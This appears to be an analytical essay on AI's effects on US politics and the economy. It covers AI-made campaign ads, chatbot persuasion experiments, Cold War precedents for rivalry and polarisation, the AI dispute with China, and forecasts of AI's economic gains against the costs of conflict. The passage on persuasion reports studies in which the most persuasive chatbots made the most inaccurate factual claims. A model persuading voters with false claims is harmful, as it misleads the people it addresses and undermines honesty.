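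Her defeat embarrassed the AI industry, which had spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it began in August 2025, and it supported candidates of both parties. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's groups changed tactics during the campaign because of a backlash from both parties. South Carolina was their biggest bet of the general election, and most of the Republicans they backed lost, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Hashim says that pro-safety groups did well. But win rates are a poor measure of influence, because a group can improve its record by backing candidates who were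 going to win anyway.

Politicians may now make AI a more partisan issue. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*. Democrats may split among themselves sooner. They won in very different kinds of places, and Irwin and colleagues expect them to struggle to agree on a policy. Mamo, for example, opposes a national ban on data centres because some regions want the investment.

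### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, according to a count reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). This was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90 per cent of the advertisements. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue.

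By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). A missing label matters much less on an invented skyline than on an invented speech, so the figure is better evidence of how often campaigns omit labels than of how many viewers they deceived. The party that placed most of these advertisements lost badly. They may still have helped it, but they clearly could not overcome a large national swing.

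### How well chatbots persuade

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. In the United States, 2,306 people took part about two months before the 2024 presidential election. On a scale from 0 to 100, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

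The smaller American effect suggests that chatbots have less influence where voters' loyalties are already fixed. The chatbots persuaded mostly by offering factual claims and evidence, not all of which were accurate. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Science published a larger study the same month, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive in three experiments with about 77,000 participants in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made chatbots up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point on a 100-point scale, which counts against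 the popular fear that AI will manipulate voters through their personal data.

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims per conversation and were also the least accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by about 16 points, compared with about 9 for the average chatbot, but that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. A month later, roughly two-fifths of the conversations' effect remained.

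These are large effects for political messages, but the participants were paid to have the conversations, and few voters seek them out. In the AP-NORC poll, 10 per cent of adults had used AI to decide whom to vote for or planned to do so. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes two collections of chatbot conversations in which between 5 and 18 per cent of the questions were political, and most of those were requests for plain facts. Suppose a tenth of voters asked a chatbot whom to support, every chatbot favoured the same candidate, and 4 in 100 of those voters switched to that candidate. The candidate would gain 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race.

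Persuasion also does not necessarily polarise voters. A chatbot that moves Trump voters towards Harris brings the two sides closer together. The danger is that people will choose chatbots that already agree with them, as they do with cable news. Agrawal and colleagues summarise theoretical models by Acemoglu and colleagues in which AI-selected feeds and AI-targeted advertisements polarise voters, and parties respond with more extreme policies. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem in these models. The models show how AI could polarise a society, but experiments with social media feeds have found only small effects, which gives some reason to doubt that the polarisation would be strong.

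### When AI reduces disagreement

Chatbots can use the same skill to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

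Chatbots can also look for a position that opposing groups share. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested this with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, and the members criticised and ranked them. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

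Both experiments had honest organisers and willing participants, but a political party has no reason to provide a chatbot that presents its opponents' case fairly. Ordinary chatbots are fairly reliable on voting procedures. Bode and Groome describe work by a Princeton researcher who found that their answers were generally accurate 92 to 95 per cent of the time, though less often in Spanish. An error rate of 5 to 8 per cent is still serious for questions about where or when to vote.

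### Protest and surveillance in China

Chinese workers cannot vote out a government that lets AI take their jobs, but they can complain and protest. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan petitioned the city authorities to limit driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu, arguing that they were taking its drivers' income. The Chinese public is nevertheless much more positive about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The survey may overstate Chinese support, because the Chinese respondents were mostly urban and well educated, and people in an authoritarian state may avoid criticising something the government promotes.

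Officials can also use AI to prevent protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), cited by Carvalho, compared records of unrest across China with local governments' purchases and found that these governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When the weather favoured protest, less unrest followed in places whose police had bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts later developed more products for both the government and private customers.

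This is a different outcome from polarisation, and arguably a worse one. AI reduced visible conflict in these places without removing its causes.

### Carvalho's argument that AI is unlike earlier machines

The Chinese research supports one part of Carvalho's case that AI's political effects could differ from those of earlier automation. He names four differences. AI replaces mental rather than physical work, so displaced workers may find no higher-skilled work to move into. It can do a far wider range of tasks than any industrial machine, a few companies can supply it to the whole world, and it matters to national security even in peacetime.

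Carvalho argues that European elites conceded the vote, public schools and welfare in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because factory owners needed workers, and workers could strike or rebel. If AI and robots did the work, and surveillance made revolt hopeless, elites would have little reason to maintain these concessions. Proposals for a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, assume that voters could still make the owners of AI pay for it. In Carvalho's example, a family converts its car factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. The family would sell nothing and employ nobody, so the state would have little to tax.

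He also warns that AI companies could absorb much of the economy and gain political power by threatening to withhold their systems, and that people might stop acquiring skills. If an AI program improved from beating half of all programmers to beating 85 per cent, fewer students would learn to program, and the same program might then beat 95 per cent of the next generation without improving further.

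Human work has not yet lost its value, since employees still receive about half of national income and unemployment is low. But the labour share is falling and young programmers are finding fewer jobs, so the trend supports his argument more than current levels do. Irwin and colleagues also report an estimate that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own research.

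Carvalho acknowledges that the premise about concentrated power is uncertain. Writing in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its cheap reasoning model, he thought the release made a monopoly less likely. Other developers have since stayed close to the leaders by copying them, though the supply of advanced chips remains highly concentrated. His argument about elites and workers does not depend on a monopoly, because cheap AI owned by thousands of companies could also replace employees.

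Voters have also opposed AI companies more than he expected. He thought that competition with China and the need for growth would lead politicians to exempt these companies from ordinary rules, including limits on land use, and that this could happen "without much political attention or opposition". Trump's policies fit the forecast about exemptions. But voters in dozens of places then used local land-use rules to block data centres, and Hashim expects the new Congress to pass stronger AI laws. Democratic institutions can still resist the industry, at least while most voters have jobs and AI companies need somewhere to build.

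The need for people's labour is also probably not the only source of their political power. Pensioners cannot strike, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Oil-rich countries are a closer comparison, because their governments can live on revenue that requires few workers. Saudi Arabia and Qatar give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one, with a large welfare state. This suggests that established institutions can survive when a government comes to depend much less on labour. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, schools and army, and Carvalho's scenario removes that need as well.

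## Whether a foreign rival unites or divides a country

Proponents of the claim expect technology to worsen rivalry abroad and polarisation at home at the same time. An old theory in sociology implies that rivalry should reduce polarisation, because people who face a common enemy put aside their own quarrels. If the theory is right, a contest with China over AI might repair some of the damage AI does to American politics. But if China gives the parties something new to fight about, the contest will add to the damage.

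### The theory and its conditions

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in the early twentieth century that a group can allow its members a good deal of independence in peacetime, but that fighting an enemy forces it to concentrate its energies and centralise its activities (*The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*). Coser (1956) developed Simmel's ideas in *The Functions of Social Conflict* and examined when conflict helps to hold a group together.

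Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed tests of the theory that conflict with outsiders unites a group. He found that the theory is easy to illustrate but holds only under certain conditions. The group usually needs some unity to begin with, leaders its members trust, and a danger that threatens all of them. Without these, its members may argue about who is to blame for the danger, or whether it exists.

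In an article that the Niskanen Center summarises, the political scientist Kenneth Schultz contrasts Russia's interference in the 2016 US election with the terrorist attacks of September 2001. After the attacks, Americans far from New York and Washington felt that they too had been attacked. Russia's interference had no such effect, because it favoured one party's candidate. In a later Gallup poll, 69 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats said that Donald Trump had done nothing wrong in connection with Russia's actions.

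### Bipartisanship and McCarthyism in the early Cold War

People who think a foreign rival unites a country usually point to the early Cold War. In early 1947 President Truman wanted money for Greece and Turkey, but the public was tired of foreign commitments. Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly told him to "scare the hell out of the American people", as Rosenberg (2025) recounts in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*. Truman spoke of a worldwide struggle against communism, and Congress approved the money and later funded the much larger Marshall Plan to rebuild Western Europe.

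Friedman (2024) used votes and polls to see how far the two parties agreed in these years. They agreed on much less than people now tend to remember:

| Issue | Evidence of agreement or division |
|---|---|
| Military budgets, 1946–61 | The House of Representatives passed them by an average of 367 votes to 2 |
| Defending South Korea, 1950 | 78 per cent of the public approved |
| The Korean War after the United States invaded the North | By 1952 only 35 per cent thought the war had been worth fighting |
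| United Nations treaties, 1953 | 64 senators sponsored a constitutional amendment to limit international agreements |

Friedman thinks the consensus lasted because Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, mostly kept to containing the Soviet Union and protecting important allies. Public support fell when Truman tried to do more in Korea.

Truman's warnings about communism also helped his opponents. Nine days after his speech on Greece and Turkey, he ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, partly to answer Republican charges that his government was sheltering communists. When communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, Republicans asked why he had not stopped them. Rosenberg notes that Truman had approved aid to the losing Nationalists the year before to protect his plans for Europe, although he had warned that the money would be wasted.

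The atomic bomb made accusations of communist disloyalty in the United States more frightening. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed American bomb secrets to Moscow. A week later the Republican senator Joseph McCarthy claimed to have a list of communists in the State Department. Some of the suspected spies were real, but McCarthy and others ruined many people's careers on little or no evidence. McCarthyism is probably the best historical example of a foreign rival and a new weapon together making a country's politics more hostile.

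McCarthyism also divided Republicans. McCarthy later attacked the Army under Eisenhower, a fellow Republican, and when the Senate condemned him in 1954, Republicans split evenly, 22 to 22. The parties' voting records in Congress stayed close together during these years. McCarthyism therefore shows that an external threat can lead to persecution and suspicion even while ideological polarisation is low.

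### What Congress did after Sputnik

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 helped settle a domestic dispute over federal aid to schools. Aid bills had repeatedly failed, partly because southern members of Congress feared that the money would bring pressure to end racial segregation. Eisenhower and his allies presented a new bill as a response to the Soviet Union and called it the National Defense Education Act. It passed in 1958 and paid for student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Rosenberg points out that its supporters came from both parties and wanted different things from it, but all agreed on competing with the Soviet Union.

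Congress also created the space agency NASA that year and roughly tripled the budget of the National Science Foundation. The Pentagon set up the research agency behind the early internet. In this case, fear of falling behind in technology produced agreement and lasting investment.

Yet the education law contained a trace of McCarthyism, because it required students who wanted a loan to swear that they did not support any organisation that taught the violent overthrow of the government. Several universities, including Harvard and Yale, withdrew from the loan programme in protest, and Congress dropped the requirement in 1962. Sputnik also gave the Democrats a way to attack Eisenhower's party, and in the 1960 presidential campaign John F. Kennedy blamed the Republicans for the supposed missile gap. An essay in Foreign Policy (2019) cites that dispute, along with McCarthyism, as evidence that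 Americans never really kept party politics out of foreign affairs.

### Myrick's tests of the theory

The Cold War is a poor test of the theory because scholars used it to build the theory. American parties moved further apart after the Soviet Union collapsed, but white southern conservatives were also changing parties, incomes were becoming less equal and cable news was growing. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, looked for evidence that did not rely on comparing whole eras.

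She distinguished two ways a threat could unite people. It could give politicians and voters information that led them to agree about the rival, which would reduce ideological polarisation on that subject. It could also make them think of themselves as Americans first and party supporters second, which would reduce affective polarisation.

To test the first, Myrick collected speeches in Congress between 1873 and 2017 about 30 countries that had caused security crises for the United States. She used a computer program to predict each speaker's party from the words alone. The more often the predictions were correct, the more polarised the debate was. If they were no better than a coin toss, Democrats and Republicans were talking about the country in the same way. Speeches are more informative than votes because votes on a single foreign country are rare. Between 2000 and 2015 Congress held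 only 18 recorded votes on North Korea, but members made 4,468 speeches that discussed it.

During a crisis, the program's accuracy dropped by about 1.2 percentage points compared with other years for the same country. When Myrick instead compared countries within the same session of Congress, the drop disappeared. Most of the unifying effect came from a handful of crises before 1940. Since the 1970s, speeches about crises have become more partisan along with the rest of American politics.

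To study public opinion, Myrick measured the gap between the two parties' supporters in approval of the president, using 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012. The gap narrowed during crises by about as much as if 4 in 100 of the president's opponents had switched from disapproving to approving. Half of this effect had gone by the next survey, usually a week or two later, and what remained could have been due to chance. Elections widened the gap by more than crises narrowed it. Unity was brief even after the attacks of September 2001, and by Myrick's measures polarisation reached a new high within two years.

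### The China experiment and its successors

A rivalry lasts for decades, unlike a sudden crisis, so in June 2019 Myrick ran an experiment on the rivalry with China, using 2,500 American adults. A fifth of them read nothing. The others read a short report, based on real intelligence assessments, about China's growing military, spying and ability to attack power grids. Half of these readers were told that the report came from non-partisan experts, and half that it came from the Trump administration.

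The report's effect depended on its named source. When the source was experts, the gap between Republicans and Democrats in how threatening they thought China was was about a third as large as among people who read no report. When the source was Trump, the gap doubled because Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not, and the partisan gap in support for using force against China also roughly doubled.

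Neither version of the report clearly made people like the other party more. People who read nothing rated their own party 53 degrees warmer than the other on a scale of 0 to 100. Reading the report reduced this gap by about 2 degrees, which could be chance. But the estimate is imprecise enough that the true reduction could be 6 degrees, which would reverse about a decade of growth in American affective polarisation. Reading for a few minutes also can't reproduce the experience of living through a long rivalry.

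When other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, they added a version of the report that came from President Biden. This time, support for tougher policies towards China rose in both parties, whoever the report came from. By then leaders of both parties were describing China as a threat, so a warning from the other party was easier to believe. But none of the four measures of affective polarisation, or how partisans feel about each other, improved.

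*Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) found in experiments that vivid threats reduced polarisation only if policymakers also agreed about them. Participants then became more willing to break international norms on the use of force against China. Greater unity at home could therefore make the rivalry more dangerous.

All these experiments took place in the United States, which is large, rich and far from its rivals. The theory may work better for small states with hostile neighbours. Myrick cites research that links political centralisation in Greece to threats from Turkey, and the break-up of Yugoslavia to the end of the Soviet threat.

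### How a divided country handles its rivals

Polarisation can also affect rivalry. Schultz argues that polarisation makes it harder for the United States to approve treaties, learn from its mistakes and keep its promises when a new party takes office. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president whose party holds 53 of the 100 seats must win over at least 14 senators from the other party. Presidents increasingly sign agreements that do not need the Senate's approval, but their successors can easily cancel them.

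The nuclear agreement with Iran is the best-known example. While President Obama was negotiating it in 2015, the Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could reverse it. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, explains that some domestic opposition can help a negotiator get better terms, because the negotiator can say that Congress would reject anything less. The advantage disappears if the opposition would reject any deal. Like the Iran deal, the AI talks and incident channel that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in 2026 are not protected by a treaty, so the next president could end them.

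Polarisation also affects which leaders can risk making peace. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, modelled two states that are initially unsure whether they can cooperate. Voters may suspect a dovish leader of being naive, while a hawk who offers friendship is safer from that charge, as Richard Nixon was when he visited China in 1972. But the rival may doubt a hawk's sincerity, so neither kind of leader has a clear advantage. Trump's friendly summits with Xi fit the pattern of a hawk offering friendship, since he began the tariff war in 2018.

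Party competition can prolong a rivalry even when both parties agree that the rival is dangerous, because each tries to look tougher than the other. Rosenberg writes that the attacks on Truman over China weighed on Lyndon Johnson when he decided in the 1960s to keep fighting in Vietnam.

Friedman rejects Schultz's pessimism about American leadership. He notes that over the past fifteen years the House has passed defence budgets by an average of 339 votes to 80, and that most voters in both parties support NATO. In his view, presidents have caused most of the controversy by taking on new goals. *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (Myrick and Wang, 2024) reports no robust evidence that American divisions embolden rivals, based on a survey experiment in China and the behaviour of rival governments after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Polarisation probably makes a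 rivalry harder to settle, but there is little sign that it provokes attacks.

### The China race in American disputes over AI

Myrick counts technological competition with other great powers among the less partisan subjects in Congress, although members disagree about where and how to invest. Politicians who agree that the United States should stay ahead of China still disagree about what the government should do about AI, and those on both sides of the main disputes cite the race with China.

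In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republican senator Ted Cruz, a leading defender of the ban, argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Democrats opposed the ban, but so did 17 Republican governors, who wanted to keep their states' power to protect residents. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The vote makes senators look more united than they were, since Cruz voted for removal only after a compromise had collapsed. Myrick had warned that nearly unanimous votes can hide disagreement.

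Trump tried again that December with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order described the United States as in a race with its adversaries. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, defended states' right to regulate. In February 2026 the White House opposed a Utah AI transparency bill written by another Republican.

Supporters of regulation also appeal to foreign rivalry. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of the most advanced AI systems, partly to find out whether adversaries could turn them into weapons. China also regulates AI, and since 2023 its companies have needed official clearance before offering many chatbots to the public. It is therefore hard to argue that every American safety rule would give China the lead, although a badly designed rule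 could still slow American companies.

Nvidia and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny the market to Huawei. Opponents replied that computing power was America's main advantage and that selling it would help China catch up. The opponents came from both parties. The Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren sponsored a bill to give American buyers priority for chips. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a separate bill that would give Congress a way to block sales, despite a campaign against it by Sacks and his allies.

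Neither dispute follows party lines neatly. Republicans have led the effort to override state laws but disagree among themselves about it, while chip sales have set the White House against members of both parties. The September AP-NORC poll suggested that the public may be more partisan about competing with other countries. Chip controls could also become a party issue after Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, if they push for stricter limits and Trump resists to protect his truce with Xi.

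## Whether the political costs could cancel the economic gains

Rivalry with China has not made supporters of the two American parties like each other more, so AI could worsen conflict abroad and at home at the same time. People might still be richer if the conflict cost less than AI added to output. Economists have estimated the gains and losses separately, and some estimates are much firmer than others.

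### Forecasts of what AI will add

In the best-known low forecast, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimated that within ten years companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks, at an average cost saving of about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives a 0.66 per cent increase in what the economy would produce with the same workers and equipment. New investment would bring the total gain to between 0.9 and 1.6 per cent.

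Acemoglu first published this forecast in 2024, and he based his estimate of savings on experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. The method is still useful, but its inputs are out of date. If AI could do 20 per cent of tasks at a saving of 25 per cent, the same multiplication would give a gain of 5 per cent.

White House economists compared his forecast with others in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), published that January. Six of the forecasts show the range:

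| Forecaster | Date | Effect on the level of output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 0.9–1.6% in the US after 10 years | AI does few tasks profitably |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | 1.5% in the US after 10 years | The boost to growth fades after the early 2030s |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | 7% worldwide after 10 years | Firms adopt AI widely |
| PwC | 2025 | 1–15% worldwide after 10 years | The result depends on trust and cooperation |
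| Alonso and colleagues | 2022 | 4.7–19.5% in the US in the long run | The gain is largest if AI mostly replaces unskilled workers |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 2024 | 20–45% in the US after 10 years | AI affects every sector at least somewhat |

All six predate the AI systems of 2026. PwC's range already includes some political effects, since its lowest figure is for a world with little trust or cooperation. Subtracting the cost of conflict from that figure would count the cost twice.

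Recent data on AI investment do not rule out the lowest forecasts, although the Council thought they seemed to. The Council cited AI investment's contribution to American output in the first half of 2025, which was 1.3 per cent at an annual rate. That figure measures spending on data centres and equipment, whereas the forecasts are about AI's effect on productivity. Building a data centre adds to that year's output even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. An annual rate of 1.3 per cent also adds only about 0.65 per cent over six months, less than Acemoglu's lowest figure.

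The paper's title refers to the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the Council asked whether AI might cause a second divergence. It noted that the economies of Pax Silica members, who belong to an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, had grown by 2.5 per cent a year since late 2022, while the G7 countries averaged 1.1 per cent. This is weak evidence, because Washington launched the partnership only in December 2025, after that growth had taken place. If AI did cause the United States and China to diverge, that would be the kind of shift in power that makes a declining state distrust a rising one.

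*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what specialists expected early in 2026. It reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting and the general public. The median forecast in every group was for American economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 1.7 per cent in official and private long-run forecasts. If AI accounted for that whole difference for ten years, output would end up about 8 per cent higher than otherwise.

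The survey also described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, economists expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, similar to the rate in the decades after the Second World War. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. The advances of late 2026 have made the rapid scenario more likely, but they do not settle the disagreement about economic effects.

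A few economists expect much more. According to the survey paper, Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labour. The Council cites a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which machines do every human task and the economy grows by 45 per cent a year. An economy growing that fast would make up a 5 per cent loss in about seven weeks, so political conflict could cancel the gains only by stopping AI or destroying much of the economy.

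### Growth and productivity in 2026

AI is already affecting growth through investment. Spending on AI helped the American economy grow at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). In October, Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the American economy to grow by 2.3 per cent over the whole year.

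Productivity growth has not sped up in the same way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) measures the increase in output per hour from a year earlier, which was at the low end of its range over the past two years. In March Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that American productivity had improved four or five years earlier, but not because of generative AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* quotes him as adding that generative AI's effects had hardly begun to appear. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, so the figures do not show that AI will fail to do so.

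Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that strong AI investment in 2026 was offsetting an energy shock from the war in the Middle East, which had kept oil above $100 a barrel. The IMF still expected world growth to slow from 3.5 to 3.1 per cent. AI did not cause that war, but this small example shows that a conflict can outweigh a year's economic gains from a technology.

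### What decoupling would cost

Economists have studied *decoupling*, the deliberate cutting of trade, investment and technology links between rivals, more closely than any other cost of rivalry. At the IMF, Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, modelled what would happen if rival countries almost stopped trading high-technology goods. Their model has three kinds of loss:

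- **Trade.** Exporters lose customers, and importers pay more for substitutes.
- **Misallocation.** Workers and capital move into industries that the country is less good at.
- **Ideas.** Countries learn less from each other's research.

The estimate of the third loss uses patents and research spending to measure how much countries had learned from each other. Foreign research added about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the leading countries between 2000 and 2013. The model stops this flow of knowledge between the rivals for eight years and then lets it recover. With all three losses combined, many economies end up about 5 per cent poorer.

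The result depends heavily on which countries take part. China loses 0.6 per cent of its output from misallocation alone if only the United States cuts it off, and 3.9 per cent if all the OECD countries do so and other countries have to choose a side. The United States loses less than 0.5 per cent from misallocation in both cases, but much more once its scientists and companies can no longer learn from China's.

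Góes and Bekkers, two economists associated with the World Trade Organization, modelled a split of the world into an American and a Chinese bloc. They assigned countries according to how they voted at the United Nations, then raised the cost of trade between the blocs until 98 per cent of that trade disappeared. In the model, world income in 2040 was about 5 per cent lower than without the split. The median loss was 4 per cent in the western bloc and 10.5 per cent in the eastern one. The eastern bloc lost more because companies in poorer countries learn a great deal from the advanced products they import.

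The break in both models is far deeper than the present one. A 2026 World Economic Forum report, with modelling by the consultancy NERA, put the current cost of fragmentation at between $213 billion and $307 billion a year, or about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of world output. The report's worst case, a complete split between east and west, would cost $6.9 trillion, or 6.4 per cent, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

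The record up to 2023 is even more reassuring. *Playing with Blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses changes in trade between 187 countries to infer how the cost of trading has changed for each pair since 2015. American imports from China fell by about 40 per cent relative to the size of the American economy, but both countries traded more with others, and trade did not shrink as a share of world output. In the paper's model of 66 economies, the changes in trading costs raised real income in the median country by 0.6 per cent.

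The 0.6 per cent reflects every change in trading costs over eight years, including many unrelated to the United States and China, so it does not show that the quarrel made the world richer. Bonadio and colleagues also leave out the loss of ideas, which is the largest part of the damage in some other models, and their data end before the tariffs of 2025. But their result does show that a partial break between two countries can do little economic damage if both can still trade with everyone else. A loss of 5 per cent is therefore a reasonable figure for a severe split but much too high for the current one.

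### What populism, partisan conflict and war would cost

The economic cost of domestic turmoil is harder to estimate because turmoil takes so many forms. The best long-run study is *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, in which Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers who held office between 1900 and 2020. They compared each populist-led country with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had followed a similar path until the populist took power. After 15 years, output per person was 10 per cent lower than in the comparison group, a loss of about 0.7 percentage points a year.

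Voters often choose populists when a country is already in trouble, and comparing it with a mix of other countries may not fully account for that trouble. But the missed trouble would have to be large and well hidden to explain the whole gap. Applying the result to technology is a bigger difficulty, because it measures the economic loss from having a populist government, whereas the studies of robots and voting found that automation moved only a few per cent of voters towards populists.

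Ordinary party conflict may also discourage investment, since companies put off building factories when they cannot predict next year's taxes. In *Partisan conflict and private investment* (2018), the economist Marina Azzimonti measured conflict by counting newspaper articles about disagreement between American politicians. Investment tended to fall after conflict rose, and she attributed about a quarter of the drop in corporate investment between 2007 and 2009 to partisan conflict. That share is uncertain because the financial crisis itself reduced investment and also caused bitter arguments over how to respond.

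War costs more than either. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) uses data on conflicts since 1945 and reports that output falls by about 3 per cent at the start of a war in the country where the fighting takes place. The loss reaches about 7 per cent within five years, more than the typical loss from a financial crisis. Countries that fight abroad can avoid most of the damage, according to Business Recorder's *Wars impose deep and prolonged economic costs on countries, IMF research finds* (2026).

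These averages are a poor guide to the cost of a war between great powers, because most wars since 1945 have been civil wars or wars between smaller states. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10 per cent of world output in its first year, largely because chip supplies would stop. China would lose about 17 per cent of its own output and the United States about 7 per cent. Some countries lost far more in the Second World War. Japan's output roughly halved between 1943 and 1945, although American output was much higher at the end of the war than at the start. A loss of 30 per cent is therefore a plausible guess for a long war between great powers, but a nuclear war could destroy much more.

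### What rivalry adds through research

Rivalry also has economic benefits. It pushes some governments to adopt new technology sooner and makes them pay for research that companies would not fund. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested the effect of this funding in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), using data on industries in rich countries and on French firms. Government research money often goes to industries that are already doing well, which would make it look more useful than it is. To avoid this bias, the three economists focused on changes in defence research spending, which mostly follow military events such as the attacks of September 2001.

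One study found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, private companies spent roughly 5 per cent more on their own research, and productivity then rose. Private research also increased in the same industry in other countries, so rivals may benefit from each other's military budgets.

The effects can last for decades. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the American agency that funded work on radar, penicillin and much else during the Second World War, through more than 2,000 contracts. Places that received this money for a particular technology went on to produce more patents in that technology, and more high-technology jobs, until at least the 1970s.

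The economic gains from the space race were more ordinary. In *Moonshot*, Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley used American intelligence on Soviet space technology to find places that already specialised in the fields where the two countries were competing. Manufacturing in these places grew faster once NASA began spending heavily, but only by about as much as one would expect from other kinds of government spending, so the research itself seems to have added little.

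These studies compare defence or space research with less research, not with the same money spent on civilian science, so they cannot show that a government needs a rival to get the benefit. The extra benefit could also be smaller for AI, because private companies already pay for most of the research.

Most military spending does not go to research. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) found that in a typical build-up, defence spending rises by about 2.7 per cent of output over two and a half years. Each extra dollar of defence spending raises output by about a dollar, but public debt also grows by about 7 per cent of output within three years. An arms race can raise a country's output while leaving its people with less to live on, because a $10 million missile adds as much to output as a $10 million clinic.

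### A worked balance

An illustrative calculation can combine these numbers. Suppose AI raises output by 7 per cent, the Goldman Sachs figure. Decoupling costs 5 per cent, and half of it would not have happened without AI, so 2.5 per cent counts against AI. Political turmoil costs 10 per cent, the figure for populist governments, and AI is responsible for a fifth of it, or 2 per cent. Then

1.07 × 0.975 × 0.98 ≈ 1.022

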